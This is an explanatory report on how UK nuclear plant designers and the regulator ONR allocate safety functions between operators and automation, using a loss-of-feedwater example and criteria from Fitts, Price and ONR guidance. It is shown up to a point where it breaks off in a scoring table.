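# Allocation of function between operators and automation in nuclear plant design

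## What allocating functions means and how UK regulation frames it

Allocation of function means deciding, during engineering design, whether people, technology or both will perform each function of a system. A nuclear power station may have thousands of functions, from holding a water level steady to stopping the chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, has written that perhaps nothing in the design of a new plant matters more than deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, quotes the remark with approval in *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors.

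### A loss of feedwater

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps drive water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. The hot water passes through tubes in the steam generators and boils a separate supply of water outside the tubes, and the steam drives the turbine. Suppose the main feedwater pumps stop replacing the water that boils away.

The water level in the steam generators soon falls to a preset limit. Sensors detect this, and the protection system cuts the current to the mechanisms that hold the control rods above the core. The rods drop under their own weight and the chain reaction stops within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat because the fission products are decaying, at about six per cent of full power at first and roughly one per cent some hours later. The low level also starts the auxiliary feedwater pumps, which send water from a storage tank to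 the steam generators, and nobody in the control room has had to do anything yet.

After the automatic response, the operators check that the rods are in and the pumps are running, and look for the cause. They adjust the flow so that the reactor doesn't cool too fast. Someone has to refill the water tank or line up another source before it runs dry. The crew must also decide whether to keep the plant hot while others repair the pumps or to cool it down, and how quickly. Plants differ in details such as which signal trips the reactor first and how long the tank lasts, but equipment typically handles the first minutes and people handle the hours that follow.

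A safety function is something a plant must achieve to stay safe, and a reactor has three basic ones. The first is controlling reactivity, which governs whether the chain reaction grows or dies away. In this event, the rods did that. The second is removing heat from the core, which the auxiliary feedwater did. The third is confining radioactive material, which needed no action because the metal cladding round the fuel, the steel of the reactor circuit and the containment building do it by staying intact. The same three functions appear in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft from July 2026.

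Before the fault, a feedwater control system had been adjusting valves minute by minute to keep the water level right. This is also automation, but a control system handles the plant's ordinary operation, whereas a safety system detects a dangerous condition and acts to prevent or limit harm. In the draft, ONR groups control systems under "safety-related systems", which have an operational purpose but also benefit safety. It expects designers to separate them from the safety systems well enough that control system faults cannot damage the safety systems or require them to act too often. The difference matters to operators because they work with the control system all day but may go years without seeing the auxiliary feedwater system start in response to a real fault.

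Both are part of defence in depth, in which designers provide several independent barriers so that each can compensate if the one before it fails. ONR follows the IAEA in counting five levels. The right-hand column below matches the feedwater event to these levels.

| Level | Aim | In the feedwater event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Sound, well-maintained pumps |
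| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Alarms, a standby pump, operators who reduce power in time |
| 3 | Control faults within the design basis | Reactor shutdown and auxiliary feedwater |
| 4 | Control severe plant conditions | Other means of cooling if auxiliary feedwater fails as well |
| 5 | Limit the consequences of a large release | Emergency response on and off the site |

A loss of main feedwater is a design basis fault, which safety systems are designed to withstand. If the auxiliary pumps and every other means of cooling also failed, the steam generators would boil dry, the water around the core would then boil off, and the fuel would overheat and begin to melt. That would be a severe accident. ONR's draft definition requires either an off-site dose above the highest level that ONR uses in judging the design basis, or a substantial quantity of radioactive material moving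 inside the plant and threatening the remaining barriers. ONR wants operators of the most hazardous facilities to study such sequences even where the calculated risk is very low, because the calculation may be wrong or incomplete, the initiating event may be worse than anyone assumed, or a safety measure may fail in a way nobody predicted. In practice, the response to a severe accident relies more on human judgement than the response to a design basis fault.

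### Licence, safety case and ALARP

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a nuclear installation without a site licence from ONR, which attaches conditions to the licence. Condition 23 requires the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for the facility's safety, to produce an adequate safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the operations are safe, together with the limits and conditions that keep them safe. For the event above, it would need to include evidence for the claims that auxiliary feedwater starts when the level falls and that staff can refill the tank in time.

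Safety cases tend to grow until only their writers can use them. In ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), Colin Tait, ONR's deputy director for capability and standards, presented new guidance as a return to the safety case's original purpose as "a practical tool used by dutyholders to manage risk". This matters for allocation because the people who refill the tank, among others, need to learn from the safety case what the designers are relying on them to do.

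The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", not to eliminate all risk. The industry usually calls this standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, and is deliberately weighted towards safety. The dutyholder weighs the money, time and trouble of a further safety measure against the risk it would remove, and may leave the measure out only if they are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Whether the dutyholder can afford the measure is irrelevant. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, ONR reduces the test to asking what more the dutyholder could do and why it shouldn't do it. For the storage tank, the dutyholder would have to explain why it should not install a larger tank or one that refills itself.

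Inspectors judge the answers using the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) and Technical Assessment Guides (TAGs). Each TAG covers how to apply the SAPs to one subject. Neither has the force of law, except where a principle restates a legal duty. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the edition that followed the Fukushima accident, warns that the principles are not sufficient by themselves as design standards, but designers still have good reason to read them closely.

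"Relevant good practice" settles many decisions without a fresh comparison of cost and risk. ONR uses the term for the controls that usually bring a risk down to ALARP in similar circumstances. A practice can be a piece of equipment, a training schedule or a method of analysis. It must fit the case and be good enough, but it need not be best practice, which may go beyond what the law requires. Approved codes of practice carry the most weight, followed by published regulatory guidance (including the TAGs), other written sources such as national and international standards, and finally unwritten industry practice. No statute mentions the concept, and a dutyholder may take a different approach if it can show that the risk is still ALARP. For a novel design, existing good practice is usually only a starting point.

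The main example for allocation of function is BS EN 61839:2014, a control room design standard that contains a procedure for analysing and assigning functions. ONR counts it as relevant good practice but cautions that it covers only nuclear safety and so does not address conflicts with security. For example, automating a function may make it more reliable but also easier for a saboteur or hacker to undermine.

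British regulators assign very few functions directly. They have firm expectations about some, notably that safety systems should start automatically in fast faults, but for most of the plant the dutyholder allocates the functions and must then justify the allocation.

### EHF.2, old and new

EHF.2, the second of the human factors principles, bears most directly on that defence. Under the 2014 edition, designers should minimise "dependence on human action to maintain and recover a stable, safe state". They should also substantiate the allocation of safety actions between humans and engineered systems, which means showing with evidence that each can do what the safety case claims.

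ONR has rewritten the principle in the July 2026 consultation draft. Under the new wording, a designer who decides to rely on people for a safety function should take account of the hierarchy of controls, ask no more than people are capable of, and support the decision with optioneering, the industry's word for a reasoned comparison of design options. The hierarchy puts passive measures such as a shielding wall first, then engineered equipment that starts automatically, then equipment that someone has to bring into service manually, and finally administrative measures such as procedures. ONR adds that using a measure near the top does not rule out lower ones that add to defence in depth.

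In the draft's explanation of the principle, ONR wants designers to minimise the need for human intervention in short timescales and to show that people can do what the safety case expects in the time available. It also wants them to plan for people who must monitor automated functions and take over when these fail. Designers should allow for the time and information these people need to maintain or regain situation awareness, which is their understanding of what the plant is doing, why, and what will happen next.

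The draft drops the general instruction to minimise dependence on people and keeps only the part that covers short timescales. If the storage tank in the earlier example lasts eight hours, a designer who relies on staff to refill it ought, under the 2014 wording, to ask whether the plant could do without them. Under the draft wording, the designer has to consult the hierarchy, compare the options and show that the crew can manage the job. The draft therefore appears to demand less for slow tasks, but the change is easy to overstate. The text supporting the 2014 principle already refers readers to a hierarchy of safety measures, and ONR keeps the preference for automatic over manual in the draft. The ALARP test, which is what is legally binding, has not changed.

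A second change is that EHF.2 no longer includes the word "substantiated". The 2014 principle calls for evidence to support the division of functions between people and automation, whichever way a function is allocated. In the draft, ONR still expects substantiation elsewhere, both of safety measures in general and of human actions, the latter through human reliability analysis (the study of how, and how often, people fail at a task). But the draft principle, now titled "Allocation of safety actions to humans", starts from the decision to rely on a person. If a designer automates a task that operators used to do well, the 2014 wording covers that choice directly, while the draft EHF.2 covers it mainly through the passage on taking over after a failure.

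That passage is the main addition, because the two sentences from 2014 do not address the position of an operator whose automation has just stopped working. ONR already directs inspectors to this concern at some length in its 2023 guide, but the draft would move it from guidance on one subject into the SAPs themselves.

It is hard to tell whether ONR intends any of this as a change of policy. In the consultation document accompanying the draft, ONR (2026) says the overall revision is meant to align the principles with current law and international standards, shorten the text, and absorb several specialised principles into higher-level ones. It gives no reason for the new EHF.2, and some of the differences may simply result from shortening the text.

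The wording may also change again. When the review began, ONR (2025) planned to publish in summer 2026, after an AI-assisted drafting phase. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) instead announced an eight-week consultation, starting on 27 July. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target date. ONR had not published the final edition as of early October, so the 2014 SAPs, with minor revisions from January 2020, remain the reference.

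### The four steps

Both versions of EHF.2 set an expectation but do not specify a method. Inspectors use the guide on allocation of function (NS-TAST-GD-064) for the method. ONR restructured the guide for Issue 5, in May 2023, to match the four-step process in BS EN 61839.

1. Identify the functions, including those for operation, safety, security and safeguards (the controls that keep nuclear material from diversion to weapons), and break them down until each is small enough to assign.
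2. Develop the criteria for allocation, and do it before allocating anything, so that nobody can fit the criteria to a choice already made.
3. Allocate each function to people, to technology or to a mixture of the two, and record the reasons.
4. Verify and validate the result: check that the design meets the standards and gives people what the task needs, then test whether people and equipment perform as the safety case claims.

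ONR expects human factors specialists to allocate functions as part of a team that may include systems engineers, safety analysts, control and instrumentation engineers, security specialists and people who operate plants. It also expects the team to work iteratively. For example, if task analysis shows that the crew cannot refill the tank in time while doing everything else the event requires, the designers have to reconsider the allocation.

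The team also has to allocate functions at two scales. It may automate a large function, such as removing decay heat, but have good reason to leave a smaller function within it to people. In the feedwater event, for example, the pumps start automatically, but people have to refill the tank.

The guide is based on the 2014 SAPs and cites them by number, so ONR will have to amend it once the new edition is out, but the next major review is not due until May 2028. The four steps do not depend on the numbering, and the following sections take them in order: listing the functions, setting the criteria, allocating the functions, and testing. Allocation takes up the most space because it covers which functions must be automatic, how far to automate the rest, how automation affects operators, when operators may override automation or the reverse, what backs up the computers, and what to leave to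 people in a severe accident. After testing, the report considers how far the same method will work for AI.

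## Listing the functions a plant must perform

Designers must list the functions a plant has to perform before they can assign them to people or machines. They do this through functional analysis, which starts from the plant's purpose and works down to the individual things that someone or something has to control. ONR refers inspectors to BS EN 61839:2014 for the method, though the text of that standard predates 2014. DIN, the German standards body, lists the 2014 European edition in its catalogue entry *Kernkraftwerke* as an adoption of *Nuclear power plants* (2000), which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for designers of new and refitted control rooms.

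### From goals to valves

IEC has designers begin with the plant's general objectives, such as generating electricity safely and effectively and protecting the public from radiation. They break the functions that serve these objectives into smaller ones until they reach control functions. A control function is a control action that a person or machine performs to achieve a goal, together with the information gathering and processing required for that action. The wording of these functions should stay neutral until the team assigns them to people or machines. DIN Media, the German standards publisher, notes in its abstract that designers build the hierarchy without dividing it between people and automation. "Replenish the tank" is therefore a function, which IEC calls a task once the team assigns it to a person.

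The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the same work functional requirements analysis in NUREG-0711, its guide to reviewing how applicants deal with human factors. One branch of its example runs from ensuring safety to removing heat from the reactor, to feed and bleed, to the pressure relief system, to a power-operated relief valve. In feed and bleed, pumps force cold water into the reactor circuit while the valve lets hot water and steam out, which cools the core without using the steam generators.

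The NRC defines a process as a combination of systems that achieves a function, and one function may have several processes. For example, auxiliary feedwater and feed and bleed both remove heat from the core. If designers went straight from "remove heat" to the auxiliary feedwater pumps, they could easily overlook the task of recognising that the steam generators have failed and opening the relief valve instead. The NRC therefore wants applicants to define every process that can carry out each function.

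According to ONR, designers can typically stop breaking down a function when it no longer contains anything to control, or when it has reached a single parameter or actuator (a device that moves something, such as a valve motor). The analysis can therefore end at a length of pipe, which contains nothing to control, or at holding the level in one steam generator by moving one valve. "Cool the plant down" needs further division because it involves temperature, pressure and many valves.

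The IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992) calls for enough detail for designers to later specify every automatic feature and define every job of the operating staff. The NRC has applicants keep breaking functions down until they reach a specific requirement for equipment, software or a human action. ONR's test is probably the easiest to use because an inspector can apply it to a single entry. The NRC's wording is risky because a list with human actions at its lowest level has already assigned some of the functions. However, the NRC treats allocation as a later step, so a careful applicant can avoid this problem.

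The IAEA concedes that no project has time to examine every possible task. It recommends covering every area of the plant and every operating condition, especially abnormal ones, but examining each area only in as much detail as the designers will use.

### Describing each function before assigning it

Under the IEC procedure, designers work out what information each function needs and what processing that information requires. They then consider enough normal, abnormal and accident conditions to establish the time requirements. According to DIN Media, the time requirements come from how functions interact during expected events. For instance, a tank that should last eight hours will do so only if something regulates its outflow. Designers then group related functions, specify the actions in each, and identify characteristics for deciding the allocation, such as DIN's examples of permitted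 reaction time and task complexity.

For each high-level function, the NRC asks applicants to state its purpose and the conditions that call for it. They must also say which readings would show that the function is available, is operating, is achieving its purpose, and can or should stop. For auxiliary feedwater, a full tank is one sign of availability, flow in the pipe shows operation, and a recovering steam generator level shows success. Designers need both flow and level readings because water can flow through the pipe and still escape through a break further along. At this stage the NRC accepts "high" or "low" in place of exact values.

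The IAEA focuses more on the performance a function requires. It asks about speed, accuracy, repeatability, hostile environments, how severe an error would be and whether anyone could correct it. It wants designers to know both the average performance required and the minimum acceptable, in normal and adverse conditions.

The IAEA also gives a good reason to list the functions before allocating them. Because automation needs a precise specification and people can cope with a vague one, a team that wants early results is tempted to leave difficult functions to people. A function that nobody has described properly may then go to the operators by default.

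The two tables below describe eight functions involved in removing heat after a loss of main feedwater. Reactor shutdown belongs to a different branch of the hierarchy, controlling reactivity, but all the times are for a reactor whose control rods have dropped.

| Function | Information needed | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start a backup water supply | Steam generator level | Is the level below its limit? | Start pumps and open valves |
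| 2. Confirm that water arrives | Flow and level at each steam generator, valve positions | Is each one receiving enough? | Open a closed valve or start a spare pump |
| 3. Regulate the flow | Steam generator level, reactor coolant temperature | More water or less? | Adjust the flow valves |
| 4. Release steam | Steam pressure, reactor coolant temperature | Is heat leaving at the right rate? | Open or close steam valves |
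| 5. Replenish the tank | Tank level, rate of use, state of other sources | When will it run dry, and what can refill it? | Connect and open another supply |
| 6. Restore main feedwater | Alarms, condition of pumps and power supplies | What failed, and is a restart safe? | Repair and restart the pumps |
| 7. Cool the plant and change to long-term cooling | Coolant temperature and pressure, water left, expected repair time | Stay hot or cool down, and how fast? | Lower temperature and pressure, then start the long-term cooling pumps |
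| 8. Cool the core without the steam generators | Level in every steam generator, coolant temperature | Has cooling through the steam generators failed? | Start feed and bleed |

The values in the second table are illustrative and do not describe a particular plant. A real team would take them from its fault analysis, operating records and site surveys.

| Function | Time available | Accuracy | Frequency | Environment at the equipment | Consequence of failure |
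|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start backup supply | 1 minute | Within 2% of the level limit | Once in 5 years | Warm, noisy pump room | Steam generators begin to boil dry |
| 2. Confirm water arrives | 10 minutes | Must tell low flow from normal | Once in 5 years | Locked pump room | A steam generator dries out unnoticed |
| 3. Regulate flow | From 10 minutes, then continuously | Level within 5% | Once in 5 years, for hours | Hot valve room | Reactor cools too fast, or a steam generator overfills |
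| 4. Release steam | 5 minutes, then continuously | Temperature within 5 °C | Several times a year | Very hot and noisy | Pressure rises until safety valves open |
| 5. Replenish tank | 8 hours | Right source and right valve | Once in 10 years | Outdoors, perhaps dark and icy | Backup supply stops |
| 6. Restore main feedwater | Hours to days | Correct diagnosis | Once in 5 years | Turbine hall, possibly with a steam leak | Plant goes on depending on the backup |
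| 7. Change to long-term cooling | Begin within 4 hours | Cooling below 50 °C an hour | Once a year, mostly planned shutdowns | Several buildings | Water runs out before cooling is complete |
| 8. Cool without steam generators | 30 minutes | Correct yes or no | Perhaps never | Containment, filling with steam | Core damage |

Functions that serve the same goal differ greatly. Starting the backup supply requires one kind of measurement and a yes-or-no decision within a minute, whereas restoring main feedwater requires a diagnosis that may take all day. Operators regularly practise changing to long-term cooling during planned shutdowns, but they may never use feed and bleed in the life of the plant. The list is also unfinished by ONR's stopping rule. "Regulate the flow" would split into one entry for each steam generator and no further, while the change to long-term cooling would split many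 times. ONR expects designers to match each function to stages of information processing, which the columns for information, decision and action roughly follow. Designers return to these stages when they choose how much of each function to automate.

### What a list can miss

ONR expects the analysis to cover normal operation, including start-up, shutdown and maintenance, as well as all the design basis faults and more severe accidents in the safety analysis. It also expects designers to include security events, safeguards, every location on the plant, and practical questions that may arise over the plant's life, such as whether anyone will still be able to repair the equipment. The effort in each area should be proportionate.

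This scope is wider than that of the IEC standard, which uses functional analysis to identify the functions performed from the main control room. In the standard, "human" refers to the control room staff. A team that followed the standard alone could miss the outdoor valve that refills the tank. The standard also limits the analysis to events that designers anticipate and leaves unforeseen situations, which are outside its scope, to the operating staff. People therefore receive every unlisted function without anyone having compared how well a person and a machine would perform it. ONR narrows this gap by including severe accidents, but only those that analysts have thought to describe.

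In *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), Casey Kovesdi of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, finds that published analyses have concentrated on safety systems and paid little attention to the equipment that produces power. Main feedwater matters to both production and safety, since it serves power production but the safety systems must respond if it is lost. Kovesdi also finds few public worked examples and argues that the guidance suits a new design better than an existing plant. A company replacing old controls usually buys a commercial system that it can configure in only a few ways, so the product determines some of the functions and their allocation.

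The IEC warns designers who modify a control room to look for areas that the change affects indirectly. The NRC wants applicants to look for new functions when a modification ties systems more closely together, for example by placing several of them under one controller.

Most new reactors evolve from earlier ones and inherit their function lists. ONR does not accept inheritance as proof that a list is complete. The dutyholder must satisfy itself that each description is accurate, although good operating experience can support part of the case. The NRC asks applicants to compare the new plant with its predecessors, explain changes to high-level functions, and consider past problems. It also lets them do less analysis where the designs are similar and the older plants ran without trouble. Less analysis is reasonable for flow regulation, which older plants will have performed many times, but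 a trouble-free record is much weaker evidence for feed and bleed, which a whole fleet may never have needed.

The IAEA cautions that repeating even well-proven approaches without question can produce unsafe systems. It also distinguishes the real plant, including its quirks of construction and layout, from the mental models that designers, analysts and operators have of it. An inherited list of functions records one of those models, and the plant may have changed since the list was written.

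Maintenance is easy to leave off the list because it happens away from the event under analysis. ONR expects dutyholders to record the supporting jobs that equipment needs, including inspection and testing, and any manual work needed after a failure. If the backup supply starts automatically, for example, someone or something must calibrate the level sensors, test the pumps and return the valves to the right position afterwards. Many of these jobs appear only once designers have chosen automation, so the list grows during allocation. The IAEA reported in 1992 that operating staff had until recently often tested reactor protection equipment themselves, and that their errors could degrade the system or shut down the reactor.

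The list should include passive functions, even if they leave nothing to control during an accident. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, a review by NRC staff, discuss reactors that rely on gravity or natural circulation for cooling. A worker who leaves a valve closed after a test, or refits a component wrongly, can defeat this cooling long before anyone needs it. Dickerson and colleagues also describe a licensing rule that the NRC proposed for advanced reactors in October 2024. It would require applicants to submit a functional requirements analysis and to allocate safety functions among active equipment, passive equipment and the inherent properties of the reactor.

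The 2014 SAPs extend the search for human actions beyond operators and maintenance workers to engineers, analysts, managers and directors who may never touch the equipment. For instance, an engineer who underestimates decay heat could leave the plant with a tank that runs out after six hours when the safety case claims eight.

ONR directs inspectors to focus on functions that contribute most to risk, occur often, or place the heaviest demands on people or technology, and on design choices that will soon be hard to reverse, rather than check thousands of entries equally. Inspectors can also compare the list with the security analysis and with the fault and protection schedule, which sets out each fault and the measures that protect against it. A fault with no matching function suggests that the list is incomplete.

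### When functions conflict

A complete list can still contain functions that obstruct each other. In ONR's example, an automated access control system protects a vital area of the plant. After a serious fault, someone may need to enter that area quickly to perform a safety function by hand. Each function looks sound on its own, and separate teams would probably miss the conflict.

In the feedwater event, the lock might be on the pump room door, and someone may have ten minutes to get in and open a closed valve. A door that stays locked when it loses power is good for security, but the electrical fault that stopped the main feedwater pumps may also have disabled the card reader. The entry for "confirm that water arrives" therefore has to list the locked door as part of the environment, and the entry for the lock has to state who may need to get in and how fast.

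Designers could keep a mechanical key in the control room, but a thief or a disloyal employee could take it. They could fit a motor to the valve and operate it remotely, but that adds equipment to maintain and perhaps a target for a hacker. They could also move the valve outside the protected area, but an intruder could reach it more easily there. ONR leaves the choice to the dutyholder but expects it to resolve the conflict and document how it did so. Because separate legislation governs security, ONR also brings its own security inspectors into such decisions.

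Safety can also conflict with production. The IAEA tells designers to check for such conflicts when they define the operators' jobs, and to give staff guidance on resolving any they cannot remove. For example, after a loss of feedwater, a company that wants to generate electricity again soon will prefer to keep the plant hot while it repairs the pumps. But this uses water from the same tank the crew needs to cool the plant down, so they must start cooling while enough remains to finish. Designers can settle much of this in advance by setting a tank level at which the crew must start cooling down, even if the pumps are not yet repaired.

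## Setting the criteria: capability lists and their limits

Once a design team has described the plant's functions, it needs criteria for assigning each one to people or machines. The best-known criteria come from air traffic control. In 1950 a US government body, the Air Navigation Development Board, paid for ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University to plan the research that a future control system would need. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) listed six things that people did better than the machines of the day and five that machines did better. In the table below, items in the same row are not counterparts.

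| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force with precision |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
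| Inductive reasoning (drawing a general rule from particular cases) | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some entries were based on measurements. Even in ideal conditions, a person needs more than a tenth of a second to begin moving a control after a signal, and pilots in tests took 1.55 seconds on average to start levelling the aircraft by instruments after being blindfolded and disoriented. Other comparisons in the report were based on opinion. The psychologists admitted, for instance, that their information on overload was very sketchy. Their only example was automatic telephone exchanges that had broken down completely when, in the view of informed people, switchboard operators would have got some of the calls through.

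Fitts and his colleagues presented the list as a starting point rather than a design rule. They warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would later build, and they made studying the relative abilities of people and machines the first objective of their proposed research. In the same chapter, they cautioned against relying on people to watch automatic machines and take over when the machines fail.

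### Comparison, leftovers and complements

Designers can use knowledge of capabilities in at least three ways, and the choice matters even for an ordinary function such as regulating backup water flow to the steam generators.

Under a comparison rule, the designer assigns a function to a person or a machine, depending on which would perform it better. According to de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, this is the literal reading of the Fitts list. For example, a controller can adjust valves for hours more steadily than a person can, so the designer assigns that function to the controller.

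Under a leftover rule, the designer automates whatever is technically feasible and gives people the rest. The designer would again assign the job to the controller, but only for conditions that could be specified at a reasonable cost. If a level sensor sticks and the controller cannot detect the fault, the operator has to take over when the function is hardest to perform. Kovesdi lists this "leftover problem" among the main criticisms of the 1951 list, though Fitts and his colleagues never recommended automating everything feasible.

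Designers often apply the rule without choosing to. *Three laws good*, a 2018 conference paper by Cook, Simpson and colleagues from the maritime arm of BAE Systems, describes how this happens in the control of moving platforms such as ships. Steering software may assume that all the control surfaces work, or that only one has failed. Handling each further failure adds combinations for engineers to verify (four surfaces that can each work or fail make sixteen), and the easiest way to limit them is to leave the remaining cases to the operator. Engineers usually justify this by saying that operators steered the vessel before. But there were probably more operators then, they steered every day, and they weren't given the task only when it had become too complex for the software. Cook and colleagues call this process "residualisation". ONR has its inspectors check allocations for a version of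 it, the belief that an operator must be able to perform a function because the technology cannot do it reliably.

Designers who follow a complementary rule share a function so that the operator and the automation cover for each other's weaknesses. The controller holds the water level while the operator chooses the target, sees the valve positions and the trend, and compares them with other readings. Automation can also back up the operator. In an example from ONR, procedures limit how far a driver may move a crane, and a protection system stops the crane if the driver exceeds that limit. A complementary rule probably best describes how people and machines work together in a plant, but a designer needs more specific criteria to decide who does what.

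### Price's decision space

A direct comparison of people and machines favors one of them even when both would perform a function badly. In *The Allocation of Functions in Systems* (1985), the American human factors specialist H. E. Price avoids this problem by plotting each function on a graph, with how well people would perform it on one axis and how well machines would on the other. Each axis has a minimum acceptable level, and a band along the diagonal contains the functions that both would perform about equally well. These boundaries divide the graph into six regions.

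| Where the function falls | What follows |
|---|---|
| Both unacceptable | Change the design |
| Only machines acceptable | Automate |
| Only people acceptable | Give it to people |
| Both acceptable, machines clearly better | Prefer automation |
| Both acceptable, people clearly better | Prefer people |
| Both acceptable, little difference | Decide on other grounds, such as cost |

The top row matters because assigning a function to people or machines does not help if the design prevents both from performing it. For example, if the pipes to the steam generators have no flow meters, neither a computer nor an operator can promptly confirm that water is arriving, so the remedy is to add flow meters.

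Two functions from the feedwater event, with invented figures, show how the graph works. Suppose the designers measure performance as the chance of success in the time available and set the minimum at 99 per cent on both axes. They estimate that automatic equipment would start the backup supply within a minute 99.9 per cent of the time, and that a crew still working out what had happened would do so 80 per cent of the time. This function therefore falls in the region where only machines are acceptable. For replenishing the tank within eight hours, they estimate 99.5 per cent for a person and 99.7 per cent for an automatic valve. The difference is smaller than the likely error in either estimate, so the designers must decide on other grounds.

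The second point would move if the conditions changed. If the tank lasted forty minutes, or a valve froze shut in winter, the human figure might fall to 90 per cent and the function would go to the machine. A function may therefore need several points, one for each set of conditions. ONR similarly asks inspectors to confirm that dutyholders have considered the move from normal to abnormal operation, since an allocation that suits one plant state may not suit another.

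The method is weakest in its estimates, because designers allocate functions early, when they know least about the equipment and the tasks. Hancock and Scallen (1996, quoted by de Winter and Dodou) argued that the allocation problem is "chronically underspecified" because nobody knows enough about the situation to describe every task in the terms of the 1951 list. The objection is at least as strong against Price's axes, which require designers to estimate how well humans and machines would perform a function, and not only which would perform it better. Rough estimates are still useful if they show that a function is far from any boundary.

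Price had already worked on allocation for the NRC, and much US nuclear guidance derives from two reports of the early 1980s. NUREG/CR-2623 reviewed the literature and described how technology had turned people from continuous controllers into supervisors. NUREG/CR-3331, *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, followed in August 1983. In it, Pulliam, Price and colleagues gave designers a procedure for assigning functions in a new plant or evaluating the assignments in an existing one. According to Kovesdi, the procedure was meant to make allocation orderly and rational. The 2015 guidance from the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, follows it closely. Its seventeen steps include checking how each allocation affects other functions. Kovesdi objects that the guidance concentrates on what one operator perceives, thinks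 and does. It contains little about how automation changes communication and trust within a crew.

### Objections to capability lists

In 1963, Jordan accepted that the facts in the lists were correct but rejected the comparison itself, because it requires the designer to describe what a person does in a machine's terms. An engineer can in principle build a machine that fits that description better than the person does, so a method meant to divide work between people and machines ends up removing the people. Jordan saw the two as complementary, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the opposite.

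James Reason described the difficulty as a dilemma in 1987. A machine should do any task that someone can describe exactly, which leaves people with the tasks nobody can describe, and these rely on a human flexibility that nobody can define either. Fitts had conceded much the same in 1962, when he argued that if engineers cannot build a machine that performs some function as well as a person, this shows only that psychologists do not yet understand how the person does it. He called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

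De Winter and Dodou reply that the dilemma is false because the 1951 list credits people with abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that nobody could describe mechanically. This reply weakens as engineers learn to automate more human abilities. De Winter and Dodou themselves note that machine learning has since made induction possible for computers, and that by 2011 computers could beat people at chess and, in some circumstances, at recognising faces.

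Dekker and Woods (2002) dispute a different assumption, that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the work. They also reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. When a controller takes over the feedwater valves, for example, the operator stops adjusting them but must now notice when the controller is acting on a false level signal. Comparing how well the operator and the controller adjust valves would miss this new task. Dekker and Woods advise developers to stop asking who does what and ask instead how to make automation a good team player.

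Engineers cannot fully follow that advice, because they still have to decide whether a valve gets a motor and whether the motor needs an operator's command. De Winter and Dodou cite Lintern's reply that nobody who wants to work with engineers can ignore the question of allocation, and they add that theories of teamwork between people and machines rarely yield testable answers. Both sides can be right. Dekker and Woods show that designers must count the new tasks that automation creates, which is a reason for better criteria, but designers still need to allocate functions.

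De Winter and Dodou's broader defence treats the list as a scientific theory that explains the allocations designers have already made. They judge it by six standards, including plausibility, simplicity and how well it generalises, and find that it captures the main regularity, which is that designers automate what machines do better. Newer models include more factors but apply to fewer situations. One of their examples, which sets the delay between messages to a car driver from the driver's age, the speed and the curve of the road, may not work outside a laboratory. This is a fair explanation of why people still cite the list and why researchers still run experiments on it. *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025), for example, tests it with a person and a robot sharing a physical task. But a theory can predict what designers do even when they choose badly, so the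 regularity does not help a dutyholder, which has to show that its choice was right.

### ONR's criteria

ONR takes a middle position. It keeps the relative strengths of people and technology among the criteria but considers simple "better than" lists unlikely to be good practice, because automation can now do traditionally human tasks and because people and technology often share a function. Inspectors should challenge a dutyholder that relies almost entirely on such lists and steer it towards the wider factors below.

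| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Law and regulation | Legal duties and regulators' expectations |
| Importance of the function | Its safety or security category, and the standard this sets for the equipment or the person |
| Maturity of the technology | How thoroughly engineers have proved it |
| Other functions | Dependence on, or conflict with, other operational, safety, security and safeguards functions |
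| Strategy | Ageing plant that needs a solution by a certain date |
| Effects on people of automating | New maintenance and recovery work; awareness of the plant, both normally and after a failure; boredom, excessive trust and risk-taking; reluctance to stop using faulty equipment; wrong assumptions about why it failed; a change from controlling to supervising |
| Effects on people of leaving it manual | Surroundings; mental and physical load; whether staff will be available in a fault; whether they can comply with the operating rules |

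The entry on automating is the longest, and most of it addresses Dekker and Woods's objection. ONR points out that the maintenance and recovery tasks that automation creates may be harder than the function it takes over, and may even make the whole system less reliable. Later sections discuss the effects on attention and skill more fully.

Price's graph has separate axes for people and machines, so a designer could overlook conditions that disable both and count on the person as a backup in them. For example, a flood may cause a valve to fail and also block the operator's path to the manual valve. Operators may also mistake a valve failure caused by a fire or flood for an ordinary breakdown.

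The criteria come first in the four-step process, to avoid what ONR calls "retrospective bias". ONR also wants the dutyholder to consider how much each criterion should count, but it prescribes no weights. The weights can decide the outcome, as in this invented comparison of two ways to replenish the tank, with scores out of five.

| Criterion | Person opens a valve | Automatic valve |
|---|---|---|
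| Reliability in the time available | 4 | 5 |
| Resistance to sabotage | 5 | 4 |
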